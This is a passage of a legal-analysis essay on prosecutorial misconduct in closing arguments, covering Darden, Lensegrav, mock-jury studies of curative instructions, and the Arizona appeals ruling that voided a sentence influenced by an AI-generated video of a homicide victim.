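- The evidence against Darden was strong.
- The defence spoke last and used the prosecutor's language against him.

Powell had good grounds for treating misstated evidence as especially serious. Jurors can tell that "animal" is an insult and can discount it, but the jurors in *Miller* had no way of telling that the blood was paint. That doesn't make insults harmless. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, thought the distinction irrelevant because a prosecutor can also prevent a fair verdict by distracting jurors from whether the defendant is guilty.

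Blackmun was most persuasive about the invited response. The defence lawyer had called the murder "the work of an animal" while arguing that only coincidence connected Darden to it. Everyone agreed that the crime was horrific, so the remark did not need a reply. The prosecutor assumed what he was supposed to prove when he applied "animal" to Darden instead of the unknown killer.

Blackmun also doubted that the judge's instructions had helped. They were general, unlike the one in *Donnelly*, and the judge may have suggested that the remarks were relevant by overruling the objection to them. Blackmun did not think the last speech had helped Darden much either, since the jury convicted him.

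The hardest disagreement was over the evidence. Blackmun thought both identifications were weak. The store owner first identified Darden after the prosecutor had pointed him out, in a courtroom where Darden was apparently the only Black man. The trial judge had excluded the boy's first identification, made from photographs, after a long argument about how the police obtained it. A federal magistrate judge who recommended overturning the conviction thought the case depended on whether jurors believed the two witnesses or Darden. In such a case, an attack on the defendant's humanity could affect whom they believed. The magistrate also noted that Darden was a Black man accused of attacking white victims.

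Blackmun accused the majority of finding the error harmless without making the state prove that the remarks had not tainted the verdict, as the rules for harmless error required. Powell replied that the strength of the evidence was relevant to whether the trial was unfair at all, so there was no constitutional error to excuse. Powell's reasoning is coherent but very hard on defendants, because strong evidence that might excuse a constitutional violation can also prevent a court from finding one, and the state then never has to prove that the remarks were harmless.

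Florida executed Darden in 1988. Since 1996, federal law has made these claims even harder to win, because a state prisoner must usually show that the state court's decision was unreasonable, not merely wrong. In *Parker v. Matthews* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated two Kentucky murder convictions that an appeals court had set aside over a closing argument. The Court said the *Darden* test was so general that state courts had a lot of leeway in applying it.

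### *State v. Lensegrav* and the bar on retrial

A defendant who wins an appeal usually gets a new trial rather than going free. Double jeopardy generally doesn't prevent a retrial, because the defendant asked a court to set the first verdict aside. A prosecutor whose misconduct led to the appeal may therefore get to try the defendant again, already knowing the defence's case.

The New Mexico Supreme Court's *State v. Lensegrav* (2025) is a rare exception. Joseph Morgas disappeared in Taos in 2019. A year later, after her husband, Aram Montoya, had stabbed her repeatedly in the neck and back, Desiree Lensegrav told police that she had wanted Montoya to beat Morgas up, but that he had choked Morgas to death. She admitted helping to hide the body and said she was afraid that Montoya would kill her too. Montoya gave conflicting accounts of which of them had killed Morgas, and admitted in an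 interview with the defence that he had implicated her because he was angry with her.

The state had built its case around Montoya but dropped him from its witness list on the day jury selection began. The prosecutor still told the jurors about Montoya's accusations in the opening statement. Over the three-day trial, he also presented inflammatory and inadmissible evidence, including allegations that Lensegrav was a witch, or "bruja", who controlled her husband through her menstrual blood.

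The court held that the New Mexico Constitution barred a retrial because the prosecutor had knowingly committed misconduct that was highly and unfairly prejudicial, with wilful disregard for a reversal on appeal. The federal rule is much narrower. Under *Oregon v. Kennedy* (1982), a defendant who asked for a mistrial can block a second trial only by showing that the prosecutor was trying to provoke that request. A prosecutor who will do anything to win usually wants a verdict from the current jury, so the federal rule rarely applies. New Mexico's rule covers a prosecutor who knows that the misconduct could get the verdict overturned and goes ahead anyway.

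*Lensegrav* differed from *Darden* in more than the insult used, so it does not show that calling a defendant a witch is worse than calling one an animal. The misconduct in *Lensegrav* began in the opening statement and affected the evidence, and jurors heard a man's accusations even though the prosecution did not plan to call him as a witness. The court was also applying its own state's constitution on direct appeal, while the majority in *Darden* was applying the minimum that the federal Constitution requires of every state.

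Barring a retrial may free a guilty person, so courts have good reason to reserve it for deliberate and extreme misconduct. But it is the only remedy on appeal that leaves the prosecution worse off than if it had never won.

### When the judge goes too far

A judge can also do harm by excluding an argument that the jury should have considered. In 2026 the Fourth Circuit overturned an MS-13 gang member's murder conviction because the trial judge had told jurors to disregard the defense's closing argument. Law360's *4th Circ. Tosses Conviction Over Axed Closing Argument* reports that the court called the instruction a "prejudicial abuse of discretion".

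That phrase means that the judge made a serious mistake and that it harmed the defendant, the same two things appeals courts look for when a lawyer breaks the rules. *Herring v. New York* helps explain why the harm can be serious. The judge in *Herring* refused to hear any argument, while jurors who receive an instruction like this one hear the argument but are told to give it no weight. If they obey, the defendant loses much of the benefit of having a lawyer speak for him.

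Wrongly restricting a closing argument does not always lead to a new trial. In *Glebe v. Frost* (2014), a Washington judge had made a defence lawyer choose between arguing that his client acted under duress and that the state had not proved its case. The state's supreme court found this wrong but harmless, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal courts had to leave that decision in place. Judges therefore have reason to use a narrow instruction, like the one in *Donnelly*, to disregard one improper sentence and leave the rest of the argument for the jury to consider.

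### Discipline and reversal rates

Lawyers who break the rules can also face professional discipline, from a private reprimand to losing their licence. In *In re Zawada* (2004), Arizona's supreme court suspended a prosecutor for six months and a day over his conduct in a murder trial, which included appeals to the jurors' fear and insults to the defence's expert witnesses. Such cases are uncommon, and defendants can't sue prosecutors instead, because prosecutors have absolute immunity from damages claims over what they say in court.

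The best-known figures come from California. *Preventable Error* (2010), by Kathleen Ridolfi and Maurice Possley of the Northern California Innocence Project, reviewed more than 4,000 state and federal appellate rulings from 1997 to 2009 on claims of prosecutorial misconduct. Courts found misconduct in 707 cases. They upheld the conviction in 548 and found the misconduct harmful in the other 159, or about 22 per cent. The report found only six prosecutors whom the state bar had publicly disciplined over roughly the same period for their handling of a criminal case.

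These numbers cover every kind of misconduct, including hiding evidence, so they don't give a reversal rate for closing arguments. They also leave out trials that ended in acquittal and remarks that nobody raised on appeal. But they show that courts usually upheld the conviction even when they found misconduct, and that discipline did little to make up for this.

### Should the rules follow practice?

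Dane Ciolino, a law professor at Loyola University New Orleans, thinks the gap between the written rules and what lawyers do is itself a problem. In *Harmonizing Legal Ethics Rules with Advocacy Norms* (2023), he argues that the rules forbid much of what good trial lawyers do. Law schools and trial manuals teach lawyers to arouse emotion, tell stories with heroes and villains, and make jurors trust them personally. According to one manual, a lawyer's credibility is the most important weapon at trial.

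Some of the techniques Ciolino describes involve no words. Lawyers take off their wedding rings or act folksy to seem more like the jurors. Clarence Darrow, the American defence lawyer, supposedly put a wire through a cigar so that jurors would watch the growing ash instead of listening to his opponent.

Ciolino mainly objects that rules courts don't enforce as written undermine the rule of law. Lawyers can't learn from the text what will get them into trouble, and officials can punish one lawyer for something they ignore in others. He considers leaving the rules alone, enforcing them more strictly, and openly allowing appeals to irrelevant matters, but recommends replacing the flat bans with a flexible standard that would forbid only "unreasonable" methods of persuasion.

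The proposal fits how judges already treat many remarks, but it starts from too broad a reading of the rules. Rule 3.4(e) bars a lawyer from telling jurors that a witness is honest. The rule still allows the lawyer to seem honest and to give a moving account of facts in evidence. Some of the conflict disappears if the rules are read as banning particular statements rather than every influence other than logic.

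A reasonableness standard would also give lawyers less warning, because they would have to guess what a disciplinary board will think reasonable. If the board looks to common practice, lawyers could make a trick acceptable by using it often enough, though a trick like Darrow's cigar would be hard to defend even if every lawyer used it.

The rules can also reasonably be stricter than the remedies, because a judge can sustain an objection to a small violation without ordering a new trial. So a low reversal rate doesn't by itself prove that courts have abandoned the rules. Ciolino's criticism is stronger where nobody objects, no court reverses and no disciplinary board acts, because the ban then mostly affects lawyers who obey it voluntarily. Courts could repeal the bans they no longer think worth enforcing, such as the one on saying "I think", and keep the bans on invented facts and appeals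 to bias.

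## Do improper arguments sway jurors, and do instructions undo the effect?

When an appeals court calls an improper remark harmless, it is guessing how the jurors reacted, because it can't rerun the trial without the remark. Psychologists can approximate this by running mock trials with and without such remarks, using volunteers as jurors. Their results suggest that improper arguments can change votes and that some instructions reduce the effect, but few experiments test the forbidden arguments one at a time.

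### How a mock-jury experiment works

Researchers rarely get to watch real juries deliberate. *Jury Decision Making*, a review of the research, explains that recordings of several federal juries in 1955 caused an outcry, and the federal government and most states then banned access to the jury room. After the outcry, a University of Chicago project ran experiments with mock juries.

Suppose researchers film the corner-shop robbery trial with actors and randomly assign volunteers to watch one of three versions. In the first, the prosecutor keeps to the evidence. The second is identical except that the prosecutor adds, "He robbed two other shops that month." The third includes that line, and the judge then tells the jury to disregard it. A large difference in guilty votes between the groups probably comes from the line or the instruction.

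The researchers need all three groups. They test whether the line matters by comparing people who heard it without an instruction to people who never heard it. They test whether the instruction helps at all by comparing people who heard the line with and without the instruction, and whether it removes the whole effect by comparing instructed jurors to people who never heard the line. Many studies leave out one of these groups, so they can't make all three comparisons.

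One limitation of mock-jury experiments is that their verdicts have no real consequences. *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* adds that experiments may be a weaker guide to real juries if they leave out cross-examination or use college students. But law professor David Sklansky's *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013) reports that comparisons of mock and real jurors have found no major, consistent differences in how they reason. For studies of closing argument, the length of the filmed trial may be a bigger problem. The lawyers' speeches can take up most of a 45-minute film, while real jurors may have listened to witnesses for weeks, so a remark in closing probably has more influence in the laboratory.

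### The *Brooks* experiments

The experiments most relevant to the law of closing argument use a speech from the trial of William Anthony Brooks, whom a Georgia jury sentenced to death in the 1970s for murdering a young woman. The prosecutor told the jurors that he believed in the death penalty and had asked for it fewer than a dozen times in seven and a half years. He compared Brooks to a cancer on the body of society and asked, "Whose daughter will it be next time?" Brooks challenged 12 of these statements. A federal appeals court thought some of them were excessive, but ruled 10 to 3 that they did not justify overturning the sentence.

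In *Due Process and the Death Penalty*, Platania and Moran (1999) showed a film based on the sentencing hearing to 160 students and 160 other adults, all eligible for jury service. Some participants heard the prosecutor's real argument, and others heard it without the 12 statements. Those who heard the statements recommended death more often, by a margin that chance alone would seldom produce.

This result is a good reason to doubt that such remarks are harmless whenever the crime is terrible. It can't show that they changed Brooks's sentence, because an average across hundreds of people doesn't reveal how his jurors would have voted. It also can't show which statements mattered, because the speech mixed personal opinion and insults with remarks about the victim and about future danger, which lawyers are sometimes allowed to make at a capital sentencing hearing.

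Platania and Small (2010), in *Instructions as a Safeguard Against Prosecutorial Misconduct*, used the same speech to test whether a judge's instructions could counter its effect. They randomly assigned 150 people, half of them students, to three versions of the film, all including the 12 statements. In the first, the judge gave only the ordinary sentencing instructions. In the second, he also warned jurors against using sympathy, passion or prejudice. In the third, he listed the prosecutor's faults, such as giving his personal opinion and misdescribing the jurors' role, and told jurors not to consider those statements in terms of sympathy, passion or prejudice.

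Platania and Small left out 33 people whose views on the death penalty would have kept them from considering both sentences, as a court would in a real capital case. The others voted as follows:

| What the judge added to the ordinary instructions | Votes for death | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 of 38 | 63% |
| A general warning | 17 of 32 | 53% |
| A specific instruction about the prosecutor's statements | 13 of 47 | 28% |

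The specific instruction seems to have had a large effect, but the general warning may have had no effect, since groups this small could easily differ by ten percentage points by chance. The court in *Caudle* pointed out that judges give jurors a similar warning in virtually every trial.

However, the figures may exaggerate the benefit of the specific instruction. Platania and Small excluded 12 people from the group that heard no warning and 18 from the group that heard the general one, but only 3 from the group that heard the specific instruction. Participants had answered the question about their views before the film, so random assignment should have spread these people more evenly. The excluded people also tended to favour life sentences. If all 33 had been included and had voted for life, the shares voting for death would have been 48, 34 and 26 per cent. The specific instruction would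 still look helpful, but not much more helpful than the general warning.

Everyone in this experiment heard the improper statements, so the results don't show whether the specific instruction undid their effect exactly. It may have overcorrected. A judge who lists a prosecutor's faults gives jurors a reason to distrust the prosecutor, and they may have discounted the prosecutor's proper arguments too.

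Participants also rated how important each statement had been to their decision, on a scale from 1 to 7. The prosecutor's stated belief in the death penalty received an average rating of 4.65 without a warning and 2.95 after the specific instruction. But the instructions did not significantly change the ratings of six statements, including the cancer comparison and the question about the next daughter. These ratings are weaker evidence than the votes, because people often don't know what influenced them.

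In an earlier experiment on victim impact testimony, Platania and Berman (2006) found that a specific instruction on how to use the testimony led to fewer death sentence recommendations than a general one. That testimony was admissible, so the experiment is only an analogy for improper argument.

### Golden rule arguments, vouching and other moves

The *Brooks* experiments tested personal opinion, insults and fear directly, but only as parts of one speech. Experiments that isolate a golden rule argument, or a lawyer vouching for a witness, are hard to find. A prosecutor who says he believes in the death penalty is giving a personal opinion about punishment, not assuring jurors that a witness told the truth.

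The nearest evidence on golden rule arguments comes from jurors who imagined someone else's position, whether or not a lawyer asked them to. In *Perspective-taking in capital punishment decisions*, Reiff, Rudkin and colleagues (2025) analysed interviews with 1,198 people who had served on capital juries between 1988 and 1995. Jurors who answered yes to all five questions about taking the perspective of the victim, or of the victim's family or friends, were an estimated 19 percentage points more likely to vote for death than jurors who answered no to all five. This relationship persisted when the researchers accounted for the jurors' views of the crime and the demographics of everyone involved. It was weaker, and fell just short of statistical significance, when they compared the first votes of jurors within the same trial.

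Jurors who took the defendant's perspective were more likely to vote for a life sentence, but this relationship did not hold once the researchers added the same controls. The researchers also found that jurors were more likely to take the perspective of white victims than of Black victims. A lawyer's request to imagine being the victim might therefore work better for some victims than for others.

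These findings are correlational, and a juror who already favours a death sentence may think more about the victim, or be more likely to remember doing so. Skorinko, LaValley, DeFreitas and Blumenthal (2024) tested for cause and effect in four experiments on perspective-taking and victim impact statements, with 881 participants in total. Reiff and colleagues describe the results as limited evidence that taking either side's perspective influences capital punishment decisions. These weak results make it doubtful that one request to trade places would often change a death sentence. But most golden rule cases are civil, and a request to put a price on an injury may affect jurors differently.

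The severity of a plaintiff's injury can also influence jurors' decisions about liability, even though it doesn't help them determine who was liable. In *From Compassion to Compensation*, Bornstein (1998) gave participants summaries of a personal injury case that differed in how badly the plaintiff was hurt. In the first of two studies, more severely hurt plaintiffs were more likely to win on liability. Bornstein varied the facts of the injury, not what a lawyer said about it, but the result still supports the worry that the cashier's terror in the corner-shop robbery could make jurors more willing to convict.

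The *Brooks* experiments provide very little evidence about racial appeals or the Reptile method. None of the 12 statements mentioned race, although the prosecutor attributed the word "hustle" to "their language, his language", which some jurors might have heard as a hint about race. His question about the next daughter resembles the Reptile method because it presents the verdict as a way to protect other people. But neither experiment tested that question separately, and a vote between life and death is a poor guide to how much money a civil jury would award.

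### Can jurors disregard what they have heard?

The research on inadmissible evidence applies best to unsworn testimony, because a fact that a lawyer adds in closing resembles a fact that a witness should not have mentioned. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined the results of 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored. When judges told jurors to ignore the evidence, it still had an effect, though a small one on average. A lawyer's objection made the evidence more influential if the judge admitted it anyway.

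Results vary much more between individual experiments than this average suggests. Sklansky lists 33 published experiments, in which instructions sometimes worked, sometimes failed and sometimes backfired. In a London School of Economics study published in 1973, mock jurors were more likely to convict a defendant who had an earlier conviction for a similar crime. An instruction to disregard the earlier conviction removed this effect completely, yet several later writers described the study as showing little or no benefit from the instruction.

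Which side the evidence favours may matter too. Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981), in *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts*, showed a filmed trial to 288 mock jurors. Inadmissible evidence had a significant effect on their verdicts when it favoured acquittal, but not when it favoured conviction. Jurors may find it harder to ignore evidence that makes them doubt a defendant's guilt, since a wrongful conviction is such a serious mistake.

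Sklansky argues that the research makes instructions look less effective than they are. Some studies compared instructed jurors only with people who had never heard the evidence. That comparison can test whether an instruction removes all of the evidence's effect, but not whether it removes any of it. Other studies used odd instructions. The instruction in a 1995 study let jurors use a defendant's earlier record to decide whether he was the person who had robbed a bank, which is close to the inference that courts usually want to prevent.

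Most studies also collected individual verdicts without letting jurors deliberate. Sklansky thinks deliberation helps because jurors have to reason aloud, and researchers have observed mock jurors reminding one another to ignore inadmissible evidence. The evidence is promising but limited, since only four of the tests that Steblay and colleagues combined measured verdicts after deliberation.

Researchers may also have been more likely to publish results showing that jurors were biased. Sklansky's criticisms give lawyers good reason to be less sure that instructions are useless, but they don't establish that an instruction works well after any particular remark.

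### Why instructions fail, and when a reason helps

An instruction to disregard a remark can backfire by drawing attention to it. According to the psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory of ironic processes, trying not to think about something can bring it to mind more often, especially when a person is mentally busy, as jurors following a complicated trial often are. Under reactance theory, people try to regain a freedom when someone restricts it, so a juror may pay more attention to a fact because the judge has forbidden her to use it.

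In an early experiment by the Chicago project, mock jurors learned that the defendant in a car accident case had insurance. They awarded more money when the judge told them to ignore the insurance than when nobody objected. *Beyond Instructions to Disregard* suggests that an objection can add to the problem by signalling that the lawyer is worried about what the jurors have heard.

Some information is also harder for jurors to set aside. In two experiments, Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009) found that mock jurors ignored evidence the judge ruled inadmissible if it was neutral, but still used it if it was unusual. Lawyers try to make closing arguments memorable, so instructions to disregard a vivid insult or a briefcase holding $6 million may not work well.

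But Sklansky points out that a judge usually asks jurors to disregard something, which is easier than forgetting it. A teacher who knows that a student has been ill can still mark an exam on its answers. The knowledge may influence her a little, but that doesn't make it pointless to try to disregard it.

Jurors seem more willing to try to disregard evidence if the judge gives them a reason related to the truth of the case. In a 1997 experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers, mock jurors ignored a wiretap recording if they were told it was unreliable, but did so less consistently if they were told it had been obtained illegally. Steblay and colleagues found the same pattern across many studies. Jurors who want an accurate verdict have an obvious reason to ignore an unreliable recording, but they may feel that ignoring an accurate one is a mistake.

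Explaining why evidence is inadmissible does not always help jurors disregard it. In a 1995 experiment by Kerri Pickel, mock jurors disregarded a defendant's earlier conviction only when the judge did *not* explain the legal basis for excluding it. A technical explanation may do little to persuade jurors to ignore information they still think is useful.

Judges can often give jurors a more convincing reason to ignore an improper closing argument than to ignore a true and relevant fact that the law excludes. They can explain that no witness supported a claim, or that a lawyer's belief doesn't make a witness honest. In *Donnelly*, for example, the judge told jurors there was no evidence for the prosecutor's remark.

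Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, tested whether reasons would work better in combination with other measures. Their participants read about a man who claimed self-defence after a fatal shooting in a bar, and learned of an old conviction that the judge told them to disregard. The researchers tried four additions to the instruction:

- The judge explained that old convictions are less relevant.
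- The defence lawyer suggested that the prosecution had brought up the conviction because its case was weak.
- Jurors promised at the start to disregard inadmissible evidence.
- Jurors gave advice on how future jurors could disregard such evidence.

In the first study, with 322 participants, only the combination of all four additions had a significant effect. The chance of a not guilty vote was about 48 per cent with none of them and 60 per cent with all four.

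The second study, with 624 participants, had all the comparison groups needed for a full test, but its results were mostly null. Hearing about the conviction did not significantly increase guilty votes, and the ordinary instruction did not significantly reduce them. Sandberg and colleagues treat the second result as further evidence that instructions don't work, though they acknowledge that the first complicates this conclusion. The first result undermines the conclusion, because there was no significant effect for the instruction to remove.

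Adding all four measures lowered the odds of a guilty vote compared with the ordinary instruction alone. But the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and only under a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. Participants who received all four measures also voted guilty less often than those who never heard about the conviction, though not significantly. The defence lawyer's suggestion may have been a good argument for acquittal, in which case the measures could have changed votes without helping jurors disregard the conviction.

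### The presumption that jurors obey

Many judges have doubted that instructions work. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1949 that all practising lawyers knew it was "unmitigated fiction" that instructions could cure prejudice. His view is too pessimistic given the experimental evidence, but that evidence doesn't support a general belief that jurors do exactly what judges tell them.

The usual reply is that the presumption is a working rule, not a finding about jurors' minds. In *Richardson v. Marsh* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court called it pragmatic and "rooted less in the absolute certitude that the presumption is true" than in a practical balance between the interests of the state and the defendant. Without such a rule, one improper sentence could end a trial after weeks of testimony, and a losing lawyer might say one on purpose.

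The Court has made exceptions where it thought the risk that jurors would not follow instructions was too great. In *Jackson v. Denno* (1964), it refused to trust jurors to ignore an involuntary confession. In *Bruton v. United States* (1968), it refused to trust them to consider a defendant's confession only against him and not against a co-defendant it also implicated. A 1997 experiment by Saul Kassin and Holly Sukel supports the Court's distrust, because mock jurors used a confession that the judge had told them to disregard.

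Sklansky thinks the courts could manage without the presumption more easily than they assume. If judges stopped trusting instructions about evidence, they would have to declare more mistrials, but not after every mistake. Most mistakes are harmless even without an instruction, because they concern a side issue or the other evidence is strong.

The presumption that jurors follow instructions is easiest to justify as a working rule during the trial, when a judge has to choose quickly between giving an instruction and declaring a mistrial. It is much harder to justify on appeal, where the court has to decide whether a remark harmed the defendant. If the presumption exists for practical reasons, a court can't also treat it as evidence that the jurors ignored the remark.

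Courts could keep the presumption that jurors follow instructions but apply it more selectively. An instruction that identifies the remark and gives jurors a sensible reason to reject it, as in *Donnelly*, deserves more trust than the general instructions in *Darden*. If the trial judge gave only a standard warning against sympathy, an appeals court should rely on something else to find that the remark did no harm, such as the strength of the evidence.

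## How have courts treated AI-generated figures that address a judge?

Unlike jurors, judges give reasons aloud when they pass sentence. In May 2025 Judge Todd Lang of Maricopa County, Arizona, praised an AI-generated video of a dead man shortly before sentencing his killer. The Arizona Court of Appeals threw out the sentence on 30 September 2026 in *State v. Horcasitas*. The case did not concern a lawyer's speech, but the court's reasons were close to those for banning unsworn testimony.

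### The video and the sentence

Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey at a red light in November 2021. Pelkey had got out of his truck and was walking towards Horcasitas's car, according to The Copper Courier. Horcasitas claimed self-defence. The first jury found him guilty, but the verdicts did not stand because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. In 2025 a second jury convicted him of manslaughter and endangerment.

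Pelkey's family and friends then gave nearly 50 written victim impact statements and ten spoken ones (Martinson, 2025, *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*). Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wasn't ready to forgive Horcasitas but believed her brother would have forgiven him. She wrote a speech for Pelkey, and her husband made a video in which Pelkey's likeness delivered it in a synthetic copy of his voice.

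The family played the video last, according to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025). The likeness first said it was "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI" from his picture and voice profile. In Wales's script, it then told Horcasitas that they could have been friends in another life and that it believed in forgiveness. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion, adds that the script called the video "a true representation" of who Pelkey was, unlike his portrayal in the courtroom. The video also included real footage of Pelkey.

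Lang said he "loved that AI" and felt it was genuine. He said Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" reflected the character he had heard about that day, and that he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the maximum sentence. He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter and remarked that this was more than the state had asked for.

News reports differ on how much more. Bot Mutiny says that prosecutors asked for nine years and the defence for seven. The ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*, relying on a local television station, put the difference at one year, which would make the request nine and a half. Nine is more likely to be right, since Bot Mutiny relied on the opinion.

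Either way, the comparison makes Lang look harsher than he was. Manslaughter carried a sentence of 7 to 21 years, and the presumptive, or ordinary, term was ten and a half. That was the maximum in this case only because the state had not alleged any aggravating factors.

### Why the court threw out the sentence

Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm, did not object when the family played the video, so the appeals court could review its use only for fundamental error, Arizona's counterpart to plain error. The defendant must show an error that went to the foundation of the case, took away an essential right or made a fair proceeding impossible.

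On appeal, Horcasitas argued that Lang had violated due process by relying on the video. He said that it carried "undue emotional weight" and that a lifelike recreation gave imagined statements an authority and authenticity they didn't deserve. The headline of Gault (2026), *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, attributes the phrase about emotional weight to the court instead of the defence. The judges' explanation was mostly about reliability.

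The state replied that the video was reliable because it showed what Wales believed her brother would have said, and the two had been close. It was also consistent with something Pelkey had written, which his brother had read at the hearing. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state and the family also argued that the video was plainly Wales's work and no different from other videos families show at sentencing.

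The three judges had no Arizona precedent on AI-generated victims, so they started from *State v. Rose*, a 2013 Arizona Supreme Court decision. Rose had murdered a police officer, and the evidence at his sentencing included photographs of the officer's young children at the grave. The supreme court thought those photographs came close to the line between acceptable and unfairly prejudicial evidence. In *Horcasitas*, the judges wrote that the AI video "crossed that line" because the photographs had captured a real moment, while the video "does not reflect actual events".

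This step in the reasoning is a little awkward. The photographs in *Rose* were a problem because they were so moving, and nobody doubted that the children had stood at the grave. A video can be false without being more moving than a photograph of a bereaved child. The judges were adding a second objection, falsity, to the one in *Rose*, and the rest of their reasoning depends on this second objection.

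That objection was about who was speaking. The video presented its words as Pelkey's thoughts, but they came "from the imaginings of the victim's sister". In the court's words, it erased "the interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would have said and Pelkey's own voice. The state's best point, that Pelkey had written something similar, doesn't answer the objection. Lang already had that writing and could have used it, without the video, to judge whether Pelkey was forgiving.

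The judges then considered the disclosure at the start of the video. They pointed to the later claim that it was a true representation of Pelkey, and wrote that "No disclaimer could cure that error."

Finally, they had to decide whether the error had harmed Horcasitas. They acknowledged that the record did not show exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but said there was "no question it played a role". They concluded that it had made the sentencing fundamentally unfair.

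This is the weakest part of the ruling as an account of what happened. A plea for forgiveness should, if anything, help a defendant, and Lang might have chosen the presumptive term without it. But the video could still have hurt Horcasitas by making evidence of provocation easier to discount. Lamm told FOX 10 Phoenix, for *Chris Pelkey's AI-generated victim impact statement draws criticism*, that according to numerous witnesses, Pelkey's last words had been a challenge to fight. A judge could treat provocation as a reason for a shorter sentence. The video instead showed a gentle man who told Lang that the courtroom had portrayed him wrongly.

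The court affirmed the manslaughter conviction, which predated the video. It also held that the family was entitled to show the real footage of Pelkey.

### How the reasoning compares with the rules of closing argument

If Wales herself had told Horcasitas, "My brother would have forgiven you," Lang would have known that this was her opinion and could have considered how well she knew her brother and whether grief had softened her view of him. Similarly, when a lawyer argues in closing that a witness must have seen the gun, jurors can compare that inference with the testimony. The video presented Wales's inference as a statement by her brother, the one person who would have known, although he never made it. The prosecutor in *Berger* did much the same when he supplied Goldie Goldstein's missing identification.

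In the video, Wales also relied on her brother's authority, much as a prosecutor relies on the government's when vouching for a witness. Nobody has a better claim to forgive a killer than the person he killed. The line about a true representation made this worse, because it was in effect a way of vouching for the figure's accuracy.

Emotion mattered less than the news coverage suggests. PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) quotes Wales as saying, "Our goal was to make the judge cry." A lawyer who said that about a closing argument would invite an objection. But under the *Viereck* test, a moving appeal is improper only if it is irrelevant to the decision, and the loss of a brother is relevant to a sentence. The court's approval of the real footage is consistent with this, since a family's film of a dead man is likely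 to be moving too.

Even real images can be unfair if their presentation adds too much emotion. In *Salazar v. State*, a Texas trial judge admitted a 17-minute montage of photographs from a murder victim's life, set to music from the film *Titanic*. The state's highest criminal court held that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the montage's value as evidence. In 2009, the California Supreme Court accepted an eight-minute home movie of a victim's family trip to Disneyland, partly because it was so clumsily shot. The emotional force of the presentation decided both cases. In *Horcasitas*, a plain recording of the synthetic speech alone would presumably have had the same fault, because Pelkey still would not have said those words.

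The court's remark about disclaimers is harder to assess. The disclosure in the video resembles a poor curative instruction. Unlike the instruction in *Donnelly*, it did not identify the claim that lacked evidence. It explained, in Pelkey's voice, how the picture and voice were made, but not that Wales had written the words. Lang almost certainly knew the figure was artificial, since he called it "that AI", but he still credited the forgiveness to Pelkey. One judge's reaction can't establish how people generally respond to such videos, but a disclaimer ought to work on an experienced judge who knows he is watching an AI recreation.

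Lawyers could read the remark in two ways. On a narrow reading, a disclaimer cannot cure the problem if the figure then calls itself a true representation. A broader reading would rule out any synthetic victim who speaks in the first person, even if a caption stayed on screen throughout saying that his sister wrote the words. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, describes the fault as one of attribution that disclosure did not cure, which is consistent with both readings. The passage about interpretive distance supports the broader one, because a caption doesn't change whose face and voice the viewer is responding to, but the judges did not have a video with such a caption before them.

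### The limits of the comparison

Victims who speak at sentencing have much looser rules than lawyers in closing argument. They generally don't take an oath or face cross-examination, and they can describe things that no witness proved at trial. Jessica Gattuso, the lawyer for Pelkey's family, said in 2025 that Arizona victims may give statements in any digital format. They can also take part in an appeal, and the docket in the Arizona Court of Appeals' *State v. Horcasitas* (2026) lists a separate brief from the family. Under these rules, the court couldn't simply hold that Wales had gone outside the record; it had to find the video too unreliable for a fair sentencing, which is a more demanding test.

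The decision at sentencing also differs from the one at trial. Paul Cassell, a law professor and former federal judge, points out in Reason's *Should a Killer’s Victim Be Able to “Speak” at a Sentencing* that the defendant's guilt is already settled by then, so the statement can't bias the verdict. A fact about the victim's character that would distract a jury from deciding who fired the gun may be proper for a judge to consider when choosing between a sentence of seven years and one of ten.

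Lang also sat without a jury. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted an expert who said that the analysis "would be very different" if a jury had been involved. Courts usually assume that judges are better than jurors at setting improper material aside, so a video like this one would be harder to defend if it were shown to a jury. Lang's comments are a reason to be less confident in that assumption. They also gave the appeals court unusually direct evidence of the video's influence, which it would not have had if a jury had chosen the sentence in private.

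Wales wrote every word, and the software supplied a face and a voice. Because the AI system did not choose what to argue, the ruling concerns who appears to be speaking and has little bearing on an AI advocate that decides for itself which arguments to make to a particular listener.

### The family's case and the new sentencing

Wales told Gault that she had meant to sway the judge and saw nothing wrong with it. She said a family has about two hours to convey 37 years of someone's life to a stranger and should have every opportunity to do it. She stressed that no jury saw the video and that the family made it only after the guilty verdict. She also thought a soundbite had given people an unfair picture of Lang. She said he spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video only once, but the remarks the court quoted refer to it several times.

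Prosecutors and Gattuso similarly defended the footage on appeal as an accurate representation of Pelkey's character, according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. They may well have been right, but a judge can accept that Pelkey was forgiving and still have no evidence that he would have forgiven this particular killing.

The family says it respects the decision. Wales plans to give her own statement again at the new hearing and, if necessary, to read aloud the script she wrote for her brother. Lang would then hear the same words from the person who wrote them, which would restore the distance the court thought the video had removed.

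Gault reported on 6 October 2026 that Lang would conduct the resentencing if the ruling held. The hearing had no date yet, and the state could still ask the Arizona Supreme Court for review. Lang could impose ten and a half years again, but he could not rely on a video he has already watched and admired. Judges ask the same of jurors when they tell them to disregard a remark.

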